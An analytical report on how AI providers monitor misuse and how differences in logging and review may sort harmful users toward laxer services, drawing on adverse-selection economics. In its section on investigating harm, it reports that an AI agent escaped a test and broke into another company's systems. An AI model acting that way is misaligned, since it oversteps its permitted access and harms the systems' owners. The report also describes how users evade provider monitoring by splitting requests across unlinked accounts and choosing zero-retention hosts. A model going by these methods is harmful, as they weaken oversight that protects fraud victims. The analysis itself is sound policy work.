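# How differences in monitoring between AI providers sort harmful users, and whether provider monitoring can still protect

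## What does an AI provider learn about its users, and how much do providers differ?

An AI provider is any company that runs a model for others to use, whether or not it built the model. In provider monitoring, software or staff check what people ask the model to do, then block requests that look criminal or dangerous, or ban or report the users who make them. Most people who use a capable model send their requests over the internet to a provider's computers, so providers are well placed to notice misuse, sometimes before anyone is harmed. But providers differ in how closely they check requests, how long they keep records and how much they ask about customers, and customers can choose between them.

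Suppose a man wants to write fraudulent emails to the customers of a small bank. One AI service asks for a phone number and a card in his name, keeps his prompts for 30 days and has staff review accounts that its software flags. Another asks for an email address and stores nothing. If the two write equally good emails at about the same price, he will choose the second. A lawyer with confidential files, or anyone else who wants privacy for ordinary reasons, may choose it too, so the second service cannot tell from the choice alone which kind of user has signed up.

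Three terms from economics and criminology describe this situation. *Adverse selection* happens when sellers cannot tell which customers are risky, and the riskiest gather at the seller whose terms suit them best. The standard example is an insurer that charges everyone the same price and ends up with the customers who expect to claim. *Screening* means setting terms or tests that lead customers of different hidden types to sort themselves. A phone check works as a screen if it deters fraudsters more than it deters other people. *Displacement* is the movement of harmful activity to another place, service or method after someone closes or watches the first one. If the fraudster loses his account at the strict service and carries on as before at the lax one, the strict service has removed a bad customer without protecting anyone else. If the lax service has a worse model, or moving is so much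 trouble that he gives up, the monitoring has prevented some harm. The outcome depends first on what each provider can see about its users.

### Who sees a request on its way to the model

The simplest case is the developer's own app. When the fraudster types into ChatGPT or Claude, one company has the text, the account and the earlier conversations, and he cannot easily opt out of the record. Providers offer businesses *zero data retention*, an arrangement under which the provider stores neither prompts nor answers after processing them. It never applied to ChatGPT's consumer plans, as The Next Web noted in *OpenAI previews Private Safety Processing to keep zero data retention*, and Anthropic's *API and data retention* lists the consumer Claude plans among the exclusions. According to Anthropic's *How long do you store my data?*, the company may take up to 30 days to remove a conversation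 from storage after he deletes it.

Many people use AI models through another company's product. The product's maker pays the model's developer for access to an API (application programming interface), which lets the product's software send requests to the model. The developer sees the text of those requests but knows only the maker's identity, and a single account key may carry requests from a hundred thousand people. Illinois ARDC, which regulates lawyers in that state, warns them that the provider of such a product, and not the lawyer, controls how long the model company keeps the text. For example, the maker of the code editor Zed has contracts requiring zero data retention for most of the models it offers, according to Zed's *AI Privacy*, so programmers who use those models through Zed get that protection without asking for it.

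Developers try to recover some of the lost detail. SpaceXSI, formerly xAI, which makes the Grok models, asks applications in its customer page *Security* to attach a "safety identifier" to requests, a scrambled code for the person behind them. SpaceXSI can then attribute a violation to one end user instead of the whole application. But the application chooses the code, so SpaceXSI learns that a particular user broke the rules but not who that user is. The privacy policy of DeepSeek, a Chinese developer, does not cover people who use its models through other companies' apps, and leaves it to those companies to explain what they do with the data.

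Customers can also buy a developer's model through a cloud company. Amazon Web Services (AWS) sells Anthropic's and OpenAI's models through a service called Bedrock, and AWS holds the account, the billing records and any stored text. Under the terms in AWS's *Data retention*, it does not pass the content on to the model's developer. On Microsoft's cloud, Anthropic processes the data itself. Which company can monitor a customer therefore depends on where the customer buys the model, and the arrangements change. When Anthropic's Claude Fable 5 came out in June 2026, AWS customers had to agree to share their data with Anthropic, as InfoQ (2026) reported; now AWS staff do any human review. For Google's cloud, the two companies' documents from late November 2026 contradict each other. Google Cloud makes sharing Fable 5 data with Anthropic a condition of use, while Anthropic states that the data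 stay in the cloud provider's environment.

Aggregators, which sell access to many companies' models through one account, further separate knowledge of who a user is from knowledge of what he asks. OpenRouter, a large aggregator, does not store prompts by default, but it keeps metadata, such as the length and timing of each request, and does not delete activity logs when customers ask. The company that runs the model receives the prompts through OpenRouter's account, so it does not know which customer sent them. DuckDuckGo, which runs a search engine that does not track its users, deliberately creates the same separation in its chat service, Duck.ai. It removes the user's IP address, the number that identifies an internet connection, so all requests appear to OpenAI or Anthropic to come from DuckDuckGo.

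Some of the models on an aggregator's list are open-weight, meaning their developers have published the trained parameters and any company with suitable computers can download them and rent out access. When another company hosts the model, the developer sees neither the text nor the customer, and the host decides how much to monitor. AWS reviews content only for models whose developer requires it. According to AWS's *Amazon Bedrock abuse detection*, it stores flagged traffic from OpenAI's other models but exempts the open-weight ones. Hosts in other countries may have to collect more information about their customers. The Chinese host SiliconFlow, citing China's Cybersecurity Law, makes customers verify their real names before they can add money to an account.

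A fraudster who runs an open-weight model on his own machine has no provider, so nobody else sees his prompts. The site he downloaded the model from may have a record that someone took a copy. How much he can do with such a model, or with an account bought from someone else, is a separate question from what is in providers' policies.

### The policies compared

Providers' data policies cover storage in far more detail than identity or payment. They also vary within a single company. Google, for instance, has one set of rules for its cloud customers and another, set out in *Abuse monitoring*, for developers who use its Gemini models directly.

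| Service and date of policy | Identity and payment | How long it keeps prompts | Who checks for misuse | Main exceptions |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| OpenAI API, 6 Nov 2026 | Account and billing details | Up to 30 days by default | Software, with staff review possible | Zero data retention after approval |
| Anthropic API, 25 Nov 2026 | Organisation account | Nothing by default for most models; 30 days for the most capable; up to 2 years for flagged chats | Software by default | Zero data retention through the sales team |
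| Google Gemini API, Feb 2026 | Developer project | 55 days | Software, then staff for flagged content | None listed |
| Google Cloud, 23 Nov 2026 | Cloud account | Up to 90 days for flagged prompts to most Google models; 30 days for all prompts to "Advanced AI" models from other developers | Software, then staff | Customers with a negotiated master agreement escape logging on most Google models |
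| AWS Bedrock, 4 and 23 Nov 2026 | Cloud account with a contact email | Nothing for older Claude models; up to 30 days for flagged traffic to OpenAI's closed models and for all Claude Fable traffic | Software; AWS staff may review Fable traffic | Zero data retention for eligible firms |
| SpaceXSI API, 10 Oct 2026 | Team account; users aged 18 or over | 30 days | A limited number of staff, where they suspect misuse | Team administrators can switch on zero data retention |
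| DeepSeek, 10 Feb 2026 | Account; payment data where relevant | As long as the account exists | Unspecified checks on user input and device data | Users of other companies' apps fall outside the policy |
| OpenRouter, 5 Dec 2026 | Account | Nothing by default; metadata for every request | Software, for child sexual abuse material | Some endpoints keep all traffic to prevent abuse |
| DuckDuckGo Duck.ai, undated | Model companies see only DuckDuckGo | Model companies delete at once, by contract | The model companies' own software | Chats that users send in as feedback |

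Few of these services ask users to identify themselves beyond creating an account and providing a way to pay. In January 2025, DeepSeek's sign-up form took an email address or telephone number, a password and in some cases a date of birth, according to BGR's report on the policy at the time. A provider that accepts only cards has some further assurance of identity, because a bank has normally checked the cardholder. SiliconFlow's real-name rule is the strictest requirement among the services here, but it applies at payment, so a customer who never adds money may never encounter it.

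A provider can keep long records without monitoring its users closely. DeepSeek keeps what users type for as long as they have an account, which is longer than any American service in the table, but it stores the data in China, where police in a victim's country may find it hard to obtain. DeepSeek also doesn't explain how it looks for abuse. A fraudster might reasonably fear a company that keeps logs for 30 days and has an active investigations team more than one that keeps logs permanently but never reads them.

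For someone who wants to avoid a record, the services differ most in how they exempt customers from logging. OpenAI requires prior approval and makes the approved customer responsible for its own users' conduct. Anthropic sends applicants to its sales team, and Google Cloud exempts customers who have negotiated a master agreement. In each case the provider gives up its record of the text in exchange for knowing fairly well who the customer is. SpaceXSI has weakened that exchange by letting a team's administrator turn on zero data retention from a settings page after accepting some terms, where the option is available, although it advises most customers against doing so. OpenRouter goes further by letting customers restrict a single request to hosts that keep nothing. It maintains a record of each host's policy and assumes that a host keeps data if the policy is unclear. This is a useful privacy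 control for honest users, but it also gives harmful users a list of services sorted by how little they keep.

Retention also increases with a model's capability. Anthropic designates its strongest systems, the Fable and Mythos models, as "Covered Models". Since 9 June 2026 it has kept prompts and answers to them for 30 days "on every platform where these models are offered", according to its *Data retention practices for Covered Models*. Older Claude models stay under the old terms. On Bedrock, AWS keeps no record of a customer's exchanges with Claude Opus 4.8, whatever retention setting the customer has chosen. A harmful user who wants to avoid logging can therefore switch to an older model from the same provider, and how much the 30-day rule protects depends on how much he loses by switching.

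All these entries will go out of date quickly. Google Cloud kept flagged prompts for up to 30 days in September 2025, and for up to 90 by November 2026. In June 2026 Anthropic's *How long do you store my organization's data?* gave deletion within 30 days as the API default, but the November documentation states that conversation content is not stored at all. Practice may not match policy either. In July 2026 the maker of Grok, then called SpaceXAI, wiped customer data after its coding tool had uploaded far more than it needed. Axios' *SpaceXAI wipes customer data after Grok uploads sensitive information* (2026) reports that in one test the tool sent 5.1 gigabytes for a task that required 192 kilobytes. SpaceXAI now returns a marker with each API answer to show whether zero data retention is on, but the marker shows only the setting, so customers still have to trust that their data is deleted.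 Harmful users likewise cannot be sure that a service that claims to keep no logs really has none.

### Checking a request without keeping it

A provider can monitor requests even under zero data retention, because its computers must hold the text in memory while they answer. During those seconds the provider can run a *classifier*, a smaller program that estimates how likely the text is to be harmful, and block the answer if the score is high. It then discards the text. Requests from customers who have zero data retention on Anthropic's Covered Models still pass through such classifiers, according to Anthropic's *Covered Models*, and OpenRouter scans even zero-retention traffic for child sexual abuse material.

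Zero-retention arrangements also have exceptions. If Anthropic's classifier flags a session, the company may keep the text for up to two years even when the customer has such an arrangement. In June 2026 it said it could keep the classifier's scores for up to seven years. US law requires providers to report apparent child sexual abuse material, so OpenAI keeps suspected images for staff to review regardless of the contract. Zero retention mostly shelters harmful users whose requests each look innocent, since a user who is flagged may still leave a record.

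That gap is serious because it is easy to split a project into innocent-looking pieces. Channel Insider's *OpenAI Challenges Anthropic's Data Retention Approach With a Privacy-Focused Alternative* reports an OpenAI spokesperson's example of somebody who asks in one conversation about weaknesses in a company's software and in another about remote access, or about what security tools can detect. Some invented numbers show how much the combination matters. Suppose one account in 10,000 belongs to a person planning a break-in, and he is 1.5 times as likely as an honest user to ask each of his questions. After one question, the chance that the account is harmful is about 0.015%, which no sensible provider would act on. After 20 questions, if each is independent evidence, the odds have grown by a factor of 1.5 to the power of 20, or about 3,300, and the chance is about 25%, which would justify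 a closer look. If he spreads the 20 questions evenly over five accounts that the provider cannot link, the chance for each account stays near 0.05%.

A classifier that keeps no record of past requests has only the first of these figures to work with each time. Anthropic's *Developing Enterprise Frontier Safeguards with our customers* justifies the 30-day rule on the grounds that sophisticated misuse can run across many sessions and accounts, which the provider can connect only by storing data for a while. It adds that thieves sometimes use an honest company's stolen credentials, and that the provider can detect this only by comparing current traffic with that customer's normal traffic.

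Investigating harm afterwards is also much harder without a log. *Who Owns This Agent?* (Chocron, Gressel and colleagues, 2026) studies this problem for AI agents, programs that use a model to act on their own by sending messages, browsing or running code. The victim of a harmful agent can see what it did but can't tell which account ran it, while the model company sees the account and the text but not what the agent did outside the company's systems. In 2026, an OpenAI agent escaped from a test and broke into the systems of Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models. Hugging Face detected and contained the attack but couldn't tell whose agent it was until its investigation connected with OpenAI's.

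The remedy that Chocron and colleagues propose requires the model company to keep logs for some period. An investigator plants a distinctive phrase, such as an unusual reference code, where the agent will read it, then asks the company to search a narrow time window of its logs for that phrase. A careful operator could have software reword everything before it reaches the model, so the researchers also plant combinations of topic and tone that the agent needs to do its job. This second method withstood such rewording in their experiments. Neither method would work under zero data retention or with a model on the operator's own computer, because no company would have logs to search.

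The police face a similar loss. SpaceXSI tells customers that it can never recover or produce content deleted under zero data retention, and "produce" includes handing it to a court. Account details and metadata may survive. An investigator could use them to show that a suspect had an account and sent 400 long requests on a certain night, which may help to place him at the keyboard, but they wouldn't show what he asked for.

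OpenAI in August 2026 and Anthropic in September each presented a middle way. OpenAI's *Offering Zero Data Retention for frontier models* (2026) announces a system called Private Safety Processing. The customer's text stays on the customer's own infrastructure, or on OpenAI's, encrypted with keys that only the customer has. Automated systems there look for patterns across related interactions. When they find one, OpenAI receives the type of activity and its severity but never the text. OpenAI can act on that signal, and a customer that wants to appeal can choose to show more. Anthropic's version, Enterprise Frontier Safeguards, likewise lets customers keep the stored data in their own cloud accounts while Anthropic's software scans a rolling window of traffic. Its flags go directly to the customer, whose staff review them.

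Deterrence depends a good deal on who receives the flag. Sending it to the customer suits a bank that worries about a rogue employee or a stolen password, since the bank wants to catch the culprit as much as Anthropic does. It would be nearly useless if the customer were the culprit. Anthropic guards against that case mainly by choosing who gets the arrangement, and it developed the system with large, well-known companies. OpenAI's design gives OpenAI information it can act on even if the customer is dishonest, though its staff would have to decide on a ban without reading what the customer wrote.

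Press coverage in August presented the two companies as opposites, as in Axios' *OpenAI previews zero-retention safety system as Anthropic requires data logs* (2026). Anthropic had written in a risk report that it expected its rule to be "unpopular with customers who have come to expect zero retention", and OpenAI's announcement was partly a bid for those customers. By November their positions were closer. Anthropic was giving eligible firms temporary zero data retention on its Fable models (until the end of the year on Bedrock). OpenAI had reserved the right to withdraw zero data retention from particular customers for particular models, with written notice, and to let staff read flagged content when needed to investigate or prevent severe harm.

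Some services aim for a stronger form of privacy called *private inference*, in which the operator of the computers cannot read the text even while the model is processing it. One way to do this is to run the model inside sealed sections of a chip that the machine's owner cannot inspect, as Tinfoil, one of the hosts behind Duck.ai, does. Automated checks are still possible, because a classifier can run inside the sealed section alongside the model. But the host has to decide in advance what the classifier may report, because it cannot read the text later.

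### Refusal is not monitoring

When a model refuses to write a fraudster's email, the refusal does not necessarily alert anyone to him. *An Approach to Technical AGI Safety and Security* (Shah, Irpan et al., 2025), from Google DeepMind, classes training a model to refuse harmful requests as a safeguard in the model itself, and monitoring and access restrictions as safeguards in the system around it. Trained refusal depends on the request, regardless of who makes it, while the surrounding system can also take account of who the user is and what he has asked before.

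A service can refuse harmful requests without monitoring its users, or the reverse. An open-weight model may have thorough refusal training, and it will turn down requests even when a person runs it at home with nobody watching. Google Cloud offers some models with looser refusals in exchange for closer monitoring. Gemini 4 Argon (Cyber Permissive), a version for security work, is the only model to which Google Cloud applies its "Frontier Models" terms, under which Google may log prompts and responses for up to 30 days. For certain Claude models on Google Cloud, customers in Anthropic's Cyber Verification Program, which gives vetted security professionals more latitude, are subject to full logging, while other users of the same models are not.

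The distinction matters when a fraudster chooses between services. After a refusal, he can reword the request and try again within a minute, as often as he likes, unless the provider is counting his attempts. A provider that keeps logs can treat the tenth attempt as evidence about the user, but one that keeps no records and doesn't link requests can't tell it from the first. OpenAI lists repeated probing of safeguards among the risks that its checks of single interactions can miss.

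## Why would harmful users choose the least-watched service?

A fraudster knows what he wants a model for, but the provider does not. Economists have studied this kind of unequal information since the 1970s, mostly in the markets for used cars and insurance. Their results explain why bad customers gather at some sellers. These results apply fairly well to AI, except on who bears the damage.

### How hidden differences sort customers

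*The Market for "Lemons"* (Akerlof, 1970) begins with used cars, where the owner knows whether a car is bad (a "lemon") but the buyer can't tell. To put the example in dollars, suppose the cars' values to their owners are spread evenly from $0 to $2,000, and each car is worth 50% more to a buyer. Every car ought to be sold. But at a price of $1,000, owners who value their cars at more than that keep them. The cars left on sale are worth an average of $500 to their owners and $750 to buyers, so nobody will pay $1,000. If the price drops to $750, the owners of the best remaining cars withdraw too, and the average value to a buyer drops to about $560. At any price, the average car on offer is worth at most three quarters of that price to a buyer, so no cars are sold.

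In insurance, as in AI, the buyer has the hidden information. Akerlof used the same reasoning to explain why Americans over 65 had such trouble buying medical insurance. When an insurer raises its price to cover the cost of sick customers, the healthiest customers drop out, those who remain are sicker on average, and the price has to rise again. In a 1956 survey, 63% of people aged 45 to 54 had hospital cover, compared with 31% of those over 65.

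Akerlof's example of village lending in India is closer to an AI service. Big-city banks lent at 6 to 10%, while village moneylenders charged 15 to 50%. Akerlof argued that a middleman who borrowed in the city to profit from the higher village rates would attract all the lemons, because he could not tell who would repay. According to a description Akerlof quotes, the moneylender "asks no inconvenient questions", but he doesn't need to, because he has known his borrowers for years and can tell who will repay. An AI provider that requires only an email address asks equally few questions, but it knows as little about its users as the middleman would about his borrowers.

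In *Equilibrium in Competitive Insurance Markets*, Rothschild and Stiglitz (1976) asked whether sellers could do better by letting customers choose among different terms. In their model, customers differ only in their chance of an accident, which they know and the insurers don't. As an invented example, if an accident costs $1,000, and half the customers have a 10% chance of one and half have a 30% chance, an insurer that fully covers everyone breaks even at a premium of $200.

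A rival now offers $800 of cover for $150. A customer who switches saves $50 but bears $200 of the cost of any accident, which averages $20 for a low-risk customer and $60 for a high-risk one. The low-risk customers switch, unless they are very averse to risk, and the high-risk ones stay. The rival collects $150 from each customer and expects to pay out $80. The first insurer is left with customers who each pay $200 and claim $300 on average, so a single contract for everyone cannot last.

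An insurer can separate high-risk from low-risk customers by offering two contracts, without having to ask anyone about their risk. High-risk customers buy full cover at a price that reflects their risk. Low-risk customers buy cheap partial cover, with a payout just small enough that high-risk customers don't prefer it. Low-risk customers lose out because they go without full cover, while high-risk customers are no better off than if they were the only customers.

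The arrangement works only if the same term costs one type of customer more than the other. Giving up $200 of cover costs the high-risk customer three times as much as the low-risk one. If it cost both the same, no contract could attract one and put off the other. Economists call this requirement the single-crossing condition. The Royal Swedish Academy of Sciences' *Markets with Asymmetric Information* (2001), written for the Nobel prize that Akerlof and Stiglitz shared with Michael Spence, describes the same condition in Spence's work on education. A degree can distinguish productive workers from others only if productive workers find it sufficiently easier to get.

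Having staff read flagged prompts seems to meet the condition. An honest user loses some privacy and faces a small risk of being banned by mistake, while a fraudster risks having his plan stopped, losing his account and perhaps being prosecuted. A phone check may not meet the condition. If the fraudster can buy a working number for a couple of dollars, the check is less of a burden to him than to an honest user who dislikes handing over her own.

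Even a pair of contracts may not last if high-risk customers are rare. Subsidising them then costs the other customers little, so an insurer can attract everyone with a single contract, which a rival can undercut as before. Rothschild and Stiglitz concluded that such a market may have no stable outcome. Stiglitz, Yun and Kosenko (2018) found in *Characterization, Existence, and Pareto Optimality in Insurance Markets with Asymmetric Information* that a stable outcome always exists once firms and customers can choose what information to disclose. Harmful users of AI are presumably rare, so competition for honest customers gives a provider little reason by itself to separate the two groups.

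### The provider may not pay for the customers it attracts

An insurer that attracts bad risks has to pay their claims, so it has to care who its customers are. When a fraudster uses an AI service to empty a pensioner's bank account, the pensioner or her bank bears the loss, and the service keeps his subscription. Its honest customers don't suffer either, since they get the same answers at the same price whoever else has an account. Criminals therefore need not drive honest users away from a lax AI service as bad cars drive out good ones in Akerlof's market. The service can operate for years with a large honest majority and a disproportionate number of criminals.

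Harmful users also lack the caution that comes from risking harm to oneself. *Moral hazard* is the tendency of people to take less care when someone else bears the consequences. *When Does Regulation by Insurance Work?* (2025), which is about insuring AI developers, notes that moral hazard is usually worse for harm to others than for harm to oneself. A fully insured driver still wants to avoid injury, but a fraudster has no such reason to hold back because the harm falls on the victims.

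In *Holding Platforms Liable*, Hua and Spier (2024) model a business in this position, a platform that charges firms for access to its users. Some of the firms are harmful, and these gain more from access than the safe ones do. The platform can spend money to find and block the harmful firms. If it isn't liable for the harm, and the harmful firms have too little money to pay for much of it, the platform lets them in and spends nothing on finding them. The victims in the model are the platform's users, but Hua and Spier note that the result would be the same if they were bystanders.

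Suppose a harmful customer pays a service $20 and has a one in ten chance of causing an injury for which a court could make the service pay. The service has a financial reason to remove him only if the expected damages exceed $200 per injury, because below that he is profitable. False alarms weaken that incentive further, since the service loses revenue when it blocks a safe customer by mistake.

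In Hua and Spier's model, charging more keeps harmful customers out if they are less willing to pay than safe customers. If they gain more from access than anyone else, a higher price drives out the safe customers first. For example, someone who expects to make $1,000 from a fraud will not be deterred by a $20 subscription.

It is less certain how far AI providers escape the consequences of harmful use. *Market Incentives for AI Safety Investment* (2026) models companies that build products on another company's AI. It assumes rather than shows that the AI provider bears neither liability nor reputational damage when something goes wrong, because the provider does not fully control what those companies do. But a provider named in news reports about a crime may well lose customers.

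### The harmful user's calculation

The fraudster's side of the choice fits in one line:

*payoff = (value of the task × model quality) − price − friction − (probability of detection × loss if detected)*

Quality is the share of the task's full value that the user can get with a given model. Friction is the trouble of opening an account and learning a new service. The loss includes every consequence of detection, from a closed account to a prison sentence.

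Suppose a harmful user has a task worth $1,000 to him and would lose $2,000 if detected. Service A's model has a quality of 1.0, while Service B's has a quality of 0.7, and B detects 2% of harmful users. Prices are equal and switching takes no effort. Using B is worth $660 to him, which is $700 minus an expected loss of $40. Using A is worth $1,000 minus $2,000 times A's detection rate. The two are equal when A detects 17% of harmful users, and if A detects more than that, he leaves for B.

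The 17% is the sum of B's 2% detection rate and 15 points from A's better model, whose $300 advantage is 15% of the $2,000 loss. If B's model improves to 0.9, the advantage shrinks to $100, or five points, and he leaves once A's detection passes 7%. If he considers moving to be $100 worth of trouble, that threshold rises to 12%. A provider with a much better model than its rivals can therefore watch its users more closely before harmful ones leave, but less so as the rivals catch up. A later section covers measurements of how far behind the less-watched models are.

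Without B, the fraudster would stay at A until its detection rate reached 50%, then give up the fraud because he could expect to lose money on it. B is his *outside option*, his best alternative to A. Suppose A's detection rate is 30%. He would still use A if it were the only service, but because B is available, he moves there and his chance of detection drops to 2%.

All this depends on the loss being large. Suppose detection leads only to a ban, and the email address and phone number for a new account cost him $20. Even if A catches him every time, he makes $980 there, against just under $700 at B, so no detection rate will drive him out. He stays and opens another account. (This assumes he can finish the job despite the ban. If he has to start again each time, the cost depends on how many new accounts he can get, which the next section covers.) The same detection rate can therefore keep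 him at A under a series of names if bans are cheap to get around, or send him to B if A can bring in the police.

Harmful users will leave A at different detection rates, depending on how much their task is worth. With the same $2,000 loss, someone whose task is worth $200 leaves once the detection rate reaches 5%, while someone whose task is worth $10,000 never prefers B. The people with the most to gain from the better model are the last to leave, so A has some chance of catching them.

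An honest user with $1,000 worth of work does the same calculation. If A bans one honest user in 1,000 by mistake and a ban costs her $200, monitoring costs her 20 cents on average, far less than the $300 she would lose by moving to a worse model. This is an example of the single-crossing condition. But a lawyer who would pay more than $300 to keep her files off A's servers will also move to B.

### From one user to the total

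Now suppose there are 1,000 harmful users with different tasks and fears, and 900 start at A and 100 at B. When A tightens its monitoring, 600 of its harmful users move to B, and A stops half of the 300 who stay. In the table, one unit of harm is the harm that one active harmful user does at A.

| | Before | After | Change |
|---|---|---|---|
| Misuse at A | 900 | 150 | −83% |
| Total harm, if users at B do as much harm as users at A | 1,000 | 850 | −15% |
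| Total harm, if users at B do half as much | 950 | 500 | −47% |

A could truthfully announce that misuse of its service had fallen by 83%, but the other two rows are the ones that matter to potential victims. If B's model is as good as A's, the 600 people who left do as much harm as before, and the only benefit comes from the 150 whom A stopped. If those 600 can do only half as much harm at B, their move prevents another 300 units of harm, twice as much as the bans did. A worse model at the lax service may therefore protect more people than good detection at the strict one.

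Tightening A's monitoring raises total harm, however, if each harmful user does more than 1.25 times as much harm at B as at A. This could happen if B's model refuses fewer requests, or if B is so careless that its users attempt things they would not have tried at A.

The move also changes each service's mix of customers. Suppose there are also 999,000 honest users, split 90 to 10 between A and B, and none of them move. At the start, one user in 1,000 is harmful at each service. After the 600 have moved, B has 700 harmful users among 100,600, or about 0.7%, while A has 300 among 899,400, or about 0.03%. B's harmful share is now about 21 times A's, so a regulator with time to inspect only one of the two companies would be right to choose B. But about 143 of every 144 people at B are honest, so an investigator who learned only that a suspect used B would have learned very little about him.

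### A measured case: website trust seals

Researchers can seldom test such predictions because customers' types usually stay hidden. Edelman (2009), in *Adverse Selection in Online “Trust” Certifications*, found a market where he could measure them. Many websites displayed a "trust" seal from a private organisation, which visitors tended to take as a sign of safety. The best-known issuer, TRUSTe, relied mainly on what applicants reported about themselves. A competitor, BBBOnLine, evaluated applicants for its privacy seal in more detail and required them to belong to a local Better Business Bureau, which had its own requirements.

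Edelman assessed which sites deserved trust using data from SiteAdvisor, a company on whose advisory board he sat. Its software visited websites, entered a new email address into each form, and counted the junk mail that arrived. It also downloaded the programs that sites offered, installed them on separate virtual computers, and scanned for spyware. Edelman compared the results with the issuers' lists of members for about half a million of the most popular sites.

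Of 924 sites with TRUSTe's seal, 50 (5.4%) were untrustworthy, compared with 2.5% of sites without it. A seal should reassure visitors only if trustworthy sites are more likely to have it than untrustworthy ones. But about 0.17% of trustworthy sites had TRUSTe's seal, compared with 0.38% of untrustworthy ones. The difference remained when Edelman accounted for the sites' popularity. It was smaller but still present when he compared only sites with sign-up forms or downloads, which have more ways to fail SiteAdvisor's tests.

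BBBOnLine's stricter seal did better, with 3 untrustworthy sites out of 287, or 1%. But the advantage was not statistically significant, and the estimate was reversed among sites with forms or downloads. The evidence that lax screening attracts bad applicants is considerably stronger than the evidence that strict screening keeps them out.

TRUSTe's members also seem to have got worse over time. None of the 61 sites it certified in July 1998 was untrustworthy, compared with 3.4% of 1,554 in January 2006. Edelman judged the earlier members by how they behaved later, so the older figures are approximate. He argued that the first members were reputable companies whose good name made the seal worth having, and that less reputable ones then applied to benefit from it. TRUSTe had little reason to turn them away, since applicants paid it up to $7,999 a year, and it had revoked two certificates in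 ten years.

TRUSTe disputed the study, objecting that SiteAdvisor was no authority on privacy and tended to err towards calling sites untrustworthy. The first objection has some force, because a site could send its users hundreds of emails a week without breaking TRUSTe's rules. The second would explain the gap only if SiteAdvisor were harsher on sites with a seal than on sites without one. The US consumer regulator, the FTC (2015), later alleged that TRUSTe had skipped more than 1,000 of its promised annual reviews between 2006 and 2013, and TRUSTe paid $200,000 as part of a settlement. According to the law firm Winston & Strawn, TRUSTe said it had missed under 10% of its reviews.

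Other seals had similar weaknesses. *Clubbing seals* (Van Goethem, Piessens and colleagues, 2014) examined certificates that vouch for a website's security. According to a conference summary published by OWASP (2015), a software security organisation, the issuers' checks were not thorough, and attackers could use the seals to find vulnerable sites.

The comparison with AI is not exact, because a website that buys a seal wants to look honest, while a fraudster who picks a lax AI service wants to avoid being watched. In both cases, though, the terms of entry are no harder for a bad applicant to meet than for a good one, so bad applicants are over-represented. The measured effect was about double, much smaller than the 21 times in the example of A and B. The strict seal also stayed small. BBBOnLine reported only 631 certificates and a backlog of applications, and later closed the privacy seal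 to new applicants.

### Assumptions that would break the model

The payoff model assumes that the fraudster knows how likely each service is to catch him. In practice he can read a privacy policy but cannot see how many investigators a company employs. If he thinks A detects 5% of harmful users when it detects 30%, he stays and may well get caught. But sorting doesn't require accurate knowledge. Rothschild and Stiglitz found that their results hold even when customers misjudge their own risk, as long as risky and safe customers differ in something that affects what they choose. A widespread rumour that B never bans anyone might be enough to draw harmful users there.

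Azevedo and Gottlieb (2017) point out that the classic models let customers differ in only one way, while evidence from insurance shows that they differ in several. Some criminals never think about detection, and some honest people care a great deal about privacy. If A's new monitoring also drives 100,000 honest users to B, B's harmful share is about nine times A's instead of 21 times, even though the amount of harm is the same.

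A more serious problem is that the fraudster can use both providers. Rothschild and Stiglitz assume that each customer buys only one policy. They argue that insurers refuse to pay twice for the same accident and so want to know what other cover a customer has. An AI user, however, can have accounts with every provider. He might give A the difficult parts of the job that look innocent and B the parts that would incriminate him. If that gets him a quality of 0.95 with a 3% chance of detection, his payoff is $890, well above the $660 he would get from B alone. A would still have him as a customer, but its records would show nothing alarming.

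A single number for a model's quality ignores that quality varies by task. B's model may write a simple fraudulent email as well as A's, in which case the user leaves A as soon as its detection rate exceeds B's 2%. If B's model cannot do the task at all, he stays at A until its detection rate reaches 50%, then gives up. The same monitoring at A could therefore prevent the harder crime but only move the email fraud to B.

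B's detection rate may not stay at 2% after 600 criminals arrive, since victims complain and police may start to investigate the company. If the rate at B rises to 10%, the fraudster tolerates up to 25% at A before leaving, and some of those who moved would be better off returning to A. However, the model holds the number of harmful users at 1,000. A service known for weak monitoring might attract people who would never have risked the attempt at A, and total harm would then fall by less than the table shows, or rise.

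## What happens after a ban, and what do providers gain from being strict or lax?

Unlike the fraudster in the previous section, many harmful users probably never compare providers. They sign up with one they have heard of, lose the account, and try another. That alone concentrates them at the providers that catch the fewest. Economists worked out why by studying banks, whose rejected applicants can apply for the same loan elsewhere.

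### Refused by one provider, admitted by the next

*Credit-Worthiness Tests and Interbank Competition* (Broecker, 1990) models banks that test applicants independently and sometimes make mistakes. As the number of banks grows, more applicants pass at least one test, and the average borrower becomes less likely to repay.

Suppose five AI providers each wrongly admit 20% of harmful applicants, and an applicant's result at one has no bearing on his result at the next. The chance that all five turn him away is 0.8 to the power of 5, or 33%, so 67% of harmful applicants get in somewhere. With ten providers, 89% do. Each provider could still truthfully report that it keeps out four in five. (AI providers let almost anyone open an account and look for misuse later, so "getting in" here means keeping an account for long enough to finish the job.)

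Refusals also change the mix of people who apply to the next provider. Suppose 1,000 people apply, 100 of them harmful, and the provider's test refuses 80% of the harmful applicants and 5% of the honest ones. The table shows what happens if everyone the first provider refuses goes on to a second with the same test, and everyone the second refuses goes on to a third.

| Pool of applicants | Harmful | Honest | Harmful share |
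|---|---|---|---|
| At the first provider | 100 | 900 | 10% |
| Refused once | 80 | 45 | 64% |
| Refused twice | 64 | 2 | 97% |

*The Winner's Curse in Banking* (Shaffer, 1997) gives the general rule. To find the ratio of good to bad applicants after a refusal, multiply the earlier ratio by the share of good applicants the test refuses and divide by the share of bad ones it refuses. Here the test refuses 5% of honest applicants and 80% of harmful ones, so each refusal cuts the ratio to one sixteenth, and nine honest applicants for every harmful one become about 0.56.

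A provider that knew about earlier bans could refuse everyone who had been banned twice and rarely be wrong. In Shaffer's model the banks don't have this information, and AI providers mostly don't either. Suppose the second provider has 1,000 first-time applicants with the same mix as the first provider's, plus the 125 people the first provider refused. It then admits 934 users, of whom 36 (3.9%) are harmful. The first provider's share is 2.3%, and the difference comes only from who applied, because both providers use the same policy and the same test.

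Shaffer looked for this effect in American bank records. The effect should be strongest at a new bank, because everyone the older banks have rejected over the years can apply there at once. Between 1986 and 1995, banks in their third to sixth years wrote off loans at roughly double the rate of mature banks, and the gap closed only in the tenth year. In their first year they wrote off less than average, presumably because loans take time to go bad. Among nearly 3,000 mature banks, those in cities with more competitors also had higher losses. Each extra competitor added only about 0.1% of the average loss rate, but the cities ranged from 4 banks to 311.

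These results fit the theory but don't prove it because, as Shaffer acknowledges, stiffer competition may also push banks to lend more aggressively. The difference between business and consumer loans does favour the theory. The number of rivals mattered for business loans but had no significant effect on consumer loans, where lenders get information about applicants from the same few credit bureaus.

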